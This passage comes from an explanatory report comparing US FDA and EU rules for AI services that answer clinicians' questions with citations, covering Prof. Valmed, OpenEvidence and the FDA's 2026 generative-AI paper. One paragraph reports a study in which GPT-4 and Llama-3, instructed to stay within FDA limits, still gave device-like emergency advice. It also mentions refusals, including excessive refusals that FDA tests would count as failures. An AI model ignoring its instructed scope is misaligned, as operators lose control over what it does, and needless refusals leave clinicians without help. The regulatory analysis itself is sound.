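The FDA can partly justify considering a product's single output or urgent use but not how often doctors open links. The maker chooses the product's output and purpose before anyone uses it, so they fit a test of intent, while the maker learns how often doctors open links only afterwards. But the maker also chooses the number of references, their order and how visible the supporting passage is. So the FDA could apply its reasoning to a confusing reference list without making the test depend on user behavior.

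Clinicians' behavior also matters somewhat under the second half of the criterion, which requires that the maker not intend professionals to rely primarily on the recommendations. If a vendor's own records showed that doctors open a source for one answer in 50, those records alone wouldn't make the service a device. But if the vendor responded by advertising how much time its users save, it would be hard to believe that it intends doctors to rely mainly on the evidence. A vendor that responded to the same figure by moving the key passage next to the dose would have a much better case, even if most doctors still didn't read the passage.

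The Senate HELP Committee's question about the FDA's evidence on automation bias also needs a more specific answer than these trials provide. They show that physicians, including trained ones, are prone to it, but not that any particular way of displaying sources makes it better or worse. A vendor could test this by giving two groups of physicians realistic answers with a few planted errors, showing one group ordinary links and the other the supporting passage on the screen, and counting how many errors each group caught in the time a clinic allows. This could serve as the usability testing that the FDA suggests for some products.

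## Prof. Valmed and the European rules

In the United States, citations can help keep decision support software out of device regulation. The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Prof. Valmed, a German service that answers clinicians' questions with references, uses much the same technology as OpenEvidence, but its maker had it certified as a medical device.

### A certified retrieval system

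Prof. Valmed takes questions in German or English and retrieves material from its own database, which holds 2.5 million documents according to Prof. Valmed's *Evidence and Publications*. These include guidelines, documents from regulators, medical society publications, and clinical studies (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*). The company has not disclosed which model it uses, but outside accounts, including *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, describe the model as a version of GPT-4.

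VDE, a German technology association that helped develop Prof. Valmed, announced in *Medical co-pilot* in April 2025 that a notified body had certified the product in Class IIb, the second highest of four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). Notified bodies are independent organizations that EU governments authorize to assess products. The company's page and Kirschner and colleagues give the same class. Certified devices carry a CE mark, which indicates that they meet EU requirements.

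VDE says it helped the company set up a quality management system and write the technical documentation. EU law also requires makers to have clinical evidence for their claims about their software's medical purpose, and to monitor the product's safety after launch. Under the instructions for use, clinicians are to report serious incidents to the company and the national authority, according to *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, a blog post by the competitor iatroX.

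According to iatroX, Prof. Valmed's instructions state that the software gives medical staff recommendations for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. They also warn that it draws on a limited set of guidelines, that recommendations may vary between countries, and that clinicians should not base a decision solely on its answers. Prof. Valmed's terms of use add that the output is not medical advice and that the software does not give patient-specific recommendations. These disclaimers resemble OpenEvidence's, but Prof. Valmed's instructions also openly state a medical purpose, so there is little doubt that the product is a medical device despite the disclaimers.

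### How the EU decides what is a device

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, predicting or treating disease. Evidence of that intent includes the label, the instructions, the maker's clinical evaluation and its advertising. As in the United States, a company that advertises help with treatment decisions can't easily avoid regulation by calling its product educational.

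The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, explains how to apply the definition in *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The guidance is not legally binding. It sets out five questions:

1. Is the product software?
2. Is it an accessory to another device, or does it control one?
3. Does it do more than store, send, compress or simply search data?
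4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own?

None of these questions concerns whether a clinician can review the basis for the output, so a diagnostic tool with perfect citations would still be a device. The guidance explicitly says that the risk of harm doesn't affect device status either.

A device's risk determines its class, and therefore how strictly the law regulates it. Rule 11 of the MDR covers software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions.

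| Harm that such a decision may cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

The rule is hard to apply to a service that answers all kinds of questions. Twice the recommended dose of apixaban could cause a fatal bleed, so on a literal reading, any service that advises on apixaban doses would be in Class III. A draft of the 2025 revision, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), is less strict, reserving the higher classes for software whose errors are "reasonably likely" to lead to such harm. Prof. Valmed could then fall in Class IIb, but neither VDE nor the company explains why it belongs there.

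Citations fit better among the maker's risk controls, the measures it takes to make errors less likely or less harmful, than as a reason to lower the software's class. A maker could argue for a lower class because Rule 11 follows an international framework that considers how important the software's information is to the decision, as well as the patient's condition, and a cited answer only informs a doctor who will also read the sources. However, the draft's test is what would happen if a doctor made the decision using incorrect information from the software, which assumes that nobody caught the error.

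### Literature search and advice about a patient

A tool that only searches the literature is not a medical device. The MDCG excludes "simple search," such as that of a library catalog, and says that software intended only to provide scientific literature or general treatment pathways does not act for the benefit of individual patients.

The draft revision limits this exclusion by no longer treating a search as simple if it contributes to a medical purpose. One example is software that searches using natural language processing. The final version came out in June 2025. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, saw useful clarifications in it but no substantive changes, so the new wording may only spell out what the guidance already meant.

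A doctor could ask a cited-answer service three questions about apixaban. If the doctor asks which trials compared it with warfarin, the service acts much like a library. If the doctor asks for the usual dose in atrial fibrillation, the service gives general information, though the natural-language example makes the status of this use less certain. If the doctor asks what dose to give the 78-year-old with a low weight and a high creatinine, the software has to combine medical knowledge with facts about one patient and recommend a treatment.

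The MDCG treats decision support of this last kind as a device. Its examples include software that calculates a drug dose for a specific patient. The draft adds software that suggests dose adjustments for patients with kidney impairment. In the United States, the same function could be exempt if it cited the drug's label and showed how the patient met the conditions for the lower dose.

A doctor can type all three questions into the same box, so a vendor in Europe has some basis for arguing that it intends its product to answer only the first two. Prof. Valmed's terms disclaim patient-specific recommendations, which could have supported that argument, but the company sought certification anyway.

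### The certified product's answers and citations

Certification does not guarantee useful citations. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the three systems on 60 descriptions of patients, many with rare rheumatic diseases. Prof. Valmed put the exact diagnosis first in 23% of cases, ChatGPT in 27% and OpenEvidence in 35%. No difference between any two systems was statistically significant.

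The references differed more noticeably. Prof. Valmed "frequently returned citations that appeared unrelated," many of them drug information sheets, while OpenEvidence consistently gave relevant ones. A drug sheet does little to help a doctor understand why the software suggested one rare disease over another. Kremer and colleagues reported this as a usability observation and didn't count the irrelevant citations. They also had Prof. Valmed search all its available sources, and a doctor who selected only guidelines might have seen better references.

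A US service that regularly gave unrelated references would have a weaker claim to the exemption. In Europe, the same flaw is a quality problem in a product that is already regulated, and it doesn't affect the product's status as a device.

Kirschner and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed in June 2025 on 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines, asking each question four times. They rated its answers correct for 76% of the questions, inaccurate for 15% and wrong for 7%. Prof. Valmed refused to answer three questions, all about diagnosing brain death, which may have been a deliberate safety measure. They found no meaningful problem with invented sources. Answers that cited an academy guideline tended to be better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.65, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 4.12).

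Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of the 16 other models and configurations tested earlier, and significantly worse than one. The questions and sample answers were already public, so any of the systems might have been trained on them. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that a CE mark shows conformity with the rules and doesn't imply better performance.

The tests behind the certification might be more informative, but Kirschner and colleagues found that neither the methods nor the results were public. Doctors therefore have to trust the notified body's judgment, much as they trust a drug regulator's. How much they should trust it depends on the evidence the assessors required. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a review of 903 AI devices authorized by the FDA, in which 24% had no clinical performance study. Devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as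 likely to face a recall. These figures are for US devices, but they show that regulators sometimes authorize devices without strong clinical testing.

The company's advertising is a poor substitute for the missing tests. The company advertises that Prof. Valmed scored 91.3% on questions from specialist training in multiple sclerosis, compared with 82.2% for GPT-4, but Kirschner and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically significant. The company also promises "traceable, auditable reasoning," but references make only the evidence traceable.

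Even so, a doctor in Europe has protections that don't depend on the citations. If Prof. Valmed's references are irrelevant, the quality system, the notified body's assessment and the reporting of serious incidents still apply. For an exempt US service, the doctor's own review takes the place of those protections, so bad references matter more. One advantage of the US rule is that it gives vendors a direct legal reason to make their sources easy to check. European vendors have a commercial reason, since they also use their sources to market their products. SAP's *Empower healthcare professionals with trusted AI-supported clinical decision-making*, a product listing for Prof. Valmed, promotes the product's "verifiable medical sources."

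### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the US idea of independent review. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is itself a medical device that a notified body must assess, such as a Class IIb device.

Article 13 of the act requires makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They should be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names explicitly), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals and practices that use the system must assign this oversight to people with the right training and authority.

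The act doesn't require citations, but a link to the right passage could help a maker comply, because it helps a doctor decide whether to override the answer. The product remains a device however well its maker carries out these duties.

The duties don't apply yet because a 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, they will apply from December 2, 2027.

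The duties could also become narrower before then. The new law lets the European Commission limit requirements that overlap with other product rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, points to a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. That would spare companies from proving the same thing twice. But the device rules would need equally clear requirements on oversight, or clinicians could lose some of the protection in Article 14.

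### Cost and delay

Critics of certification usually say that it costs too much and slows products down. Kirschner and colleagues write that the testing, documentation and monitoring take substantial resources and are a heavy burden for small companies. They also ask which of the questions doctors used to type into Google need a certified product, which inevitably costs more. Prof. Valmed charges a subscription, while OpenEvidence is free to clinicians. Duodecim, a Finnish maker of decision support, says its certification took "a substantial financial and mental investment," though it expects the CE mark to help it compete.

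Updates may be a bigger problem for AI than the initial cost. A significant change to a product may require a new assessment, so a certified service could keep using an old model after its competitors have moved on to newer ones. The neurology results fit this concern, since the one system that did significantly better than Prof. Valmed was a reasoning model that searched only two neurology websites, though its average advantage was small, at 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

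A delay in updating the sources could do more harm than an old model. If adding a new guideline required a lengthy assessment, a certified service might keep giving outdated advice, such as the 2016 US recommendation on aspirin, with citations that supported it. A sensible process would let a maker add guidelines quickly under a procedure the notified body had already approved, and require full reassessment only for changes to how the software works.

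VDE answers the complaint about speed by saying Prof. Valmed was certified in "a very short period of time" because its developers planned for the legal requirements from the start. VDE is a partner in the project and has an interest in saying so, and it does not give the number of months or the cost. Kremer and colleagues make a stronger defense. They argue that certification exists to secure safe and reliable use through risk management, traceability and quality checks, and that this can justify a modest loss of benchmark performance.

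Slower updates should also keep independent tests of a certified product relevant for longer than tests of a service that changes as often as OpenEvidence, provided users can tell which version they have. Kirschner and colleagues tested version 2.0.1 of Prof. Valmed but warn that users might not notice when the software changes.

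## The FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI and the replies

The FDA has also begun to consider how to regulate medical AI that keeps changing after release. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19 under docket number FDA-2026-N-7874. Generative AI is software, such as a language model, that produces new text, images or other content. The paper has 30 pages and 26 questions, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring AI devices to market.

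The FDA stresses that the paper is only for discussion. It is not draft or final guidance and changes no policy. The agency left open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas about development and premarket review fit existing processes, but that monitoring after release may need new authority. The January 2026 guidance remains the FDA's position on decision support.

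The paper also covers only software that is a device, so it doesn't apply to a cited-answer service that meets all four statutory criteria. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices, which many developers urgently want to know. But the FDA's paper shows how the agency thinks about how strongly an answer directs its user and whether the user can judge it, both of which are relevant to the exemption. It also suggests what vendors might face if they lost the exemption.

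### The FDA's position in 2024

The agency had described the underlying problem in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a summary for its Digital Health Advisory Committee. One example is a phone app in which a user enters an herb and a drug. The app reports whether the literature says they interact and summarizes the type of interaction. The FDA generally doesn't enforce device requirements for such an app. If the maker rebuilt it with generative AI for the same purpose, the new version might direct patients to a different combination or report an interaction that doesn't exist.

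Like a cited-answer service, this app searches the literature and summarizes it. The main differences are that patients use the app and that it relies on enforcement discretion, not on the exemption for decision support. The FDA was concerned that generative software can go beyond its stated purpose unless the maker controls it well. Because a product's design is evidence of its intended use, a maker that controls the software poorly may have trouble showing that it intended only a literature summary.

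The FDA also asked the committee what a maker should disclose, such as whether a device is meant "only to recall information versus generate new recommendations." A cited answer can do both in consecutive sentences. "The label lowers the dose for patients who meet two of three conditions" recalls information, while "this patient should take 2.5 mg" is a recommendation. The distinction identifies the sentences for which a doctor most needs a source, but it doesn't determine whether a service is exempt, because Congress allowed exempt software to make recommendations.

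A vendor that lost the exemption might not be able to use the 510(k) route, because the FDA thought generative AI would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness than an older device with the same purpose. The vendor would then need premarket approval or De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of devices with low to moderate risk. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to stay exempt, and so to interpret the independent-review criterion generously.

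### Two axes of risk

In the 2026 paper, the FDA suggests rating each generative AI function on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts, with four levels: giving non-directive information, giving information that directs action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

A risk score for a future cardiovascular event is non-directive, while telling a patient to seek emergency care is directive. Innolitics lists further examples from the paper. When software only provides information, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, but advising on insulin doses or on whether someone with chest pain should go to an emergency department carries much more. When software acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would pose less risk than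 starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

On these scales, a recommendation to give the 78-year-old 2.5 mg of apixaban twice daily directs action, and an error could lead to a stroke or a serious bleed. A link to the drug label would not make the recommendation less directive. It could reduce the risk in practice by giving the doctor a chance to catch a wrong dose, but neither scale directly measures whether the user can review the basis of an answer.

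Reviewability has a much larger role in the statute than in the discussion paper. If a service meets the statute's other three criteria, whether clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations determines whether the device rules apply. In the discussion paper, the user's ability to judge an output is one of several factors that might raise or lower the risk of something that is already a device. Covington adds that the FDA doesn't explain how positions on the two scales correspond to Classes I to III, or how much testing each position would require.

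### When information becomes direction

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA considers an output more directive the more specific, personal or focused on action it is, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should." Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive. The same reasoning would apply to a line telling clinicians to verify every answer, since an output that gives a dose is just as specific with that line added.

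A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on. A doctor might first ask which trials compared apixaban with warfarin, then ask when the label lowers the dose. The doctor might then give a patient's age, weight and creatinine and ask what to prescribe. The service would have gone from summarizing literature to choosing a treatment for one patient, with no obvious point where its purpose changed. Innolitics reports that the FDA would assess such tools on realistic conversations, not only on opening questions.

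The sources a doctor needs change as the conversation becomes more specific. The ARISTOTLE trial is a good citation for the first answer, but the last answer needs the label's dosing section. If the service searched only once, or kept its early references on the screen, the doctor could see a specific dose beside papers about a general question. A vendor could reduce this problem by searching again whenever the doctor adds facts about the patient, and by showing which references belong to which answer.

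Under the January guidance, a conversation that reaches a single recommended dose may still qualify for enforcement discretion. But if the doctor then reports that the patient has started bleeding in the brain, the question becomes urgent, and in the FDA's view citations can no longer satisfy the independent-review criterion.

In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether instructions alone could keep a model within the exemption. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria for decision support, told the models to comply, and asked about preventive care and emergencies. The models generally complied on preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave the kind of specific, time-critical advice that the FDA treats as device output.

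The experiment used older general models without the filters or retrieval of a commercial service, so it can't show how often such services do this now. It also didn't test citations. It does suggest that a vendor can't rely on an instruction in the prompt to keep a service within its intended use. A separate check that detects urgent questions might work better, but a clinician with a bleeding patient may be better off with fast, correct advice from a regulated device than with a refusal from an exempt one. According to Innolitics, the FDA's proposed tests would count excessive refusals as failures.

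### Whether the user can judge the answer

The FDA's paper comes closest to the independent-review criterion when it discusses who uses the software. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to tell whether an output is reliable. The agency also asks a similar question about functions used by generalists rather than specialists. The FDA notes that considering whether a user has enough clinical knowledge to evaluate an output independently appears consistent with the criterion.

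If so, meeting the criterion depends on the reader as well as the sources. Given a link to a trial of a rare cancer drug, an oncologist might be able to review a recommendation that a family physician could not, even if both could open the full paper. This matters for cited-answer services because clinicians often use them for questions outside their specialty.

A strict version of this idea would be hard to apply. Congress wrote the exemption for health care professionals without requiring them to be specialists in each question's subject, and generalists make sound decisions in many fields. A vendor also can't easily tell how much a particular doctor knows about a drug. A more workable test would be whether the sources suit the intended users. Most doctors can apply the three conditions on the apixaban label, but an answer based on twelve conflicting trials might need a plain explanation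 of how they differ. The January guidance already recommends sources that the intended user can understand.

Hall Render also mentions laboratory tests and software that measures or processes signals, whose users may have no way to assess whether an output is correct. A doctor may have nothing to compare such an output with, but can check a dose against a linked drug label. This difference supports the vendors' case for citations, at least when a single source contains the answer.

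Arnold & Porter caution that the discussion paper doesn't exactly match the rules on decision support and doesn't change them. A vendor therefore doesn't have to prove that every user is an expert. But a vendor that tells the FDA its users can review its sources should expect the FDA to ask which users it means.

### Testing software the way clinicians are tested

For premarket review, the FDA is considering an approach modeled on how doctors qualify. Medical schools and licensing boards can't test a doctor on every patient, so they test general abilities and then watch the doctor work under supervision. A maker of a generative AI device would run a large set of prepared tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results under real or realistic clinical conditions. The tests would have to cover the finished product, including its search system and instructions, because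 good results for the underlying model alone wouldn't be enough.

Innolitics lists ten abilities that the benchmarks might cover. None is specifically about whether an answer's sources support it, but several come close:

- **Uncertainty:** False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. A confident answer based on the 2016 aspirin recommendation would be an example.
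- **Quantitative analysis:** This includes doses that depend on weight or kidney function, as the apixaban dose does.
- **Communication:** This includes the risk of automation bias.
- **Reliability:** The software should give consistent results when testers repeat or reword a question.

A maker could also use such tests to check whether citations support the answers, with little extra work, since it would already have the questions, the answers and qualified judges. The FDA wants the judges, including any language models, to be independent of both the maker and the company that developed the underlying model. This would rule out a maker grading its citations with the same model that chose them.

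The FDA describes five ways to confirm the results clinically: tests on past patients' data, "shadow deployment," simulated consultations with trained actors, clinicians' judgments of outputs on real cases, and prospective studies. In shadow deployment, the software runs during real care but doesn't affect it. Shadow deployment can show whether the answers and references are good, but not whether doctors open the references or use them to catch errors. A simulated consultation could test both, if the researchers planted errors and gave the doctors a realistic amount of time.

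Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Her more important objection is that the FDA doesn't discuss how a maker should decide in advance what a generative device must achieve, although the pass marks depend on that decision. For a cited-answer service, one requirement might be that every recommended dose comes with a source stating that dose for a patient like the one described. Without such a requirement, a vendor could report that 90% of its references are relevant, and no one could tell whether that was good enough.

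Competency testing also rests on a different kind of trust from independent review. Patients don't check the evidence behind a licensed doctor's decisions, because the doctor has passed exams and completed supervised training. If the FDA authorized a device that had passed comparable tests, doctors would have grounds to rely on it without reading every source. Vendors of exempt software must not ask doctors for that kind of reliance. If a vendor advertised excellent test results as a reason to trust its answers, the service might sound more like a device. Presenting the same results as information for judging the answers would follow the FDA's advice to disclose validation.

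### Changes to search, and monitoring after release

Engineers might change a cited-answer service without changing its language model, for example by adding a journal, using a different ranking method, or allowing fewer passages into the prompt. The FDA says changes to several components could affect a device, including retrieval strategies, models, prompts and safety filters. It suggests that a maker could repeat its original benchmarks after a change and compare the results.

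The comparison would need to include the references as well as the answers. Suppose a new ranking method moved the apixaban label from first place to twentieth, and a general review replaced it in the prompt. The model might still answer "2.5 mg" from its training, so a vendor that tested only the accuracy of the answers would see no difference. But the doctor would have lost the source that made the dose easy to check.

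The FDA is considering a range of controls for changes, from records in the maker's own quality system to authorization before the change takes effect. One option is a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes planned changes and how it will test them, and the FDA authorizes them in advance. Hall Render sees a tension because generative systems may change in ways a maker can't fully specify beforehand. A maker could probably plan for new editions of guidelines, but it would be harder to plan for an update to a model it rents from another company.

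When a device uses a rented model, the FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information, including known limitations and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to this file in their applications, but would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective. FDA reviewers might learn a good deal about the model from the file, but a doctor could not use it to find out why a particular answer cites a particular paper.

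The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward. Makers might rerun benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this trade because a premarket study tests one version at one time, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells help with such work, but its argument applies well to services that cite sources, since both the medical literature and the software change constantly. However, monitoring finds some errors only after they have reached patients. Lenz adds that the FDA's device center has offered similar trades before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

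Reviewing samples could be especially useful for checking citations, because a clinician with an hour for a few answers could open the references, look for newer guidelines and notice omissions. A doctor rarely has time to do this during an appointment. The device rules don't require an exempt service to arrange such reviews or publish the results.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they offered competing advice. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

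The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) defends the exemption most clearly. The Chamber represents device makers, AI model developers and health systems, among other businesses. It wants the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device, applying the exclusions in section 520(o), and only then to assess risk. It also asks the FDA to clarify that neither the use of generative AI nor the clinical setting should by itself determine whether a function is a device. This follows the statute, which excludes no particular technology, and it would prevent the two-axis scheme from replacing the four criteria.

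The Chamber agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make an answer less directive, but complains that the FDA offers no clear test for what would. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. Such examples would help vendors of cited answers, because the January guidance has none about a service that accepts any question.

The Chamber is also concerned that small differences in how the FDA describes a product could lead to very different burdens, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. The exemption already creates such a sharp boundary, as the FDA's chemotherapy and depression examples show. Congress created that boundary, so the FDA can't replace it with a gradual scale on its own.

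The Chamber argues that the risk of a patient-facing tool depends on what happens between its output and a clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. If the FDA applied this reasoning to tools for clinicians, the treating doctor would be that reviewer, and the risk would depend on how carefully doctors check. The trials in which physicians often accepted wrong advice suggest that the FDA shouldn't assume a thorough review. The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it could imply that software has humanlike abilities, and prefers tests of specific tasks. Checking whether a reference supports a dose would be a good task to test.

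Other groups put more emphasis on manufacturers' responsibilities. ATA Action, a telehealth group, called for manufacturer accountability, plans for authorizing changes in advance, and joint federal and state programs for trying out new products (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The American Medical Association, in a press release on generative AI, has urged risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for reporting, patients wanted stronger reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules.

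Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, though in her experience this doesn't always happen. She thinks hospitals should also vet the tools and use them responsibly. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would be a large change, because device status under current law depends on intended use.

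These views divide verification differently, but doctors and vendors can't do the same checks. A doctor can compare one dose with one label and knows things about the patient that the service doesn't. Only the vendor can readily test thousands of answers to measure how often the references fail to support them, or whether a recent update made the answers worse. The exemption relies on the doctor's checks and doesn't require the vendor's. Requiring vendors to measure and publish how well their citations support their answers would fill much of this gap without full device review, though the FDA might need new authority to impose that requirement on exempt software.

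The published discussion of the paper includes little about citations. The law firms' accounts cover directiveness, testing and monitoring in some detail, but none discusses whether inline references let a clinician review an answer.

### What the FDA has done since

A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper will help the FDA develop future guidance. Covington warns that the guidance could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and important guidance followed only years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy partly through decisions on individual products.

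The FDA has few such decisions on generative AI to build on. The spokesperson said the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none that used generative AI. However, in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc that Innolitics describes as a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. The spokesperson and Innolitics may define generative AI devices differently, since Innolitics also says that UpDoc's conversational software runs on top of a fixed protocol. A service that answers open-ended medical questions would be much broader than UpDoc's product.

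The FDA is also running a pilot program called TEMPO that lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. A similar arrangement might suit a company that is unsure of the regulatory status of its cited-answer service, because it could measure how clinicians use the references while the FDA observed.

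Many companies seem to prefer staying outside the device rules. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space." She said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that companies are focusing on functions such as administrative work and following established guidelines until the agency clarifies what it needs.
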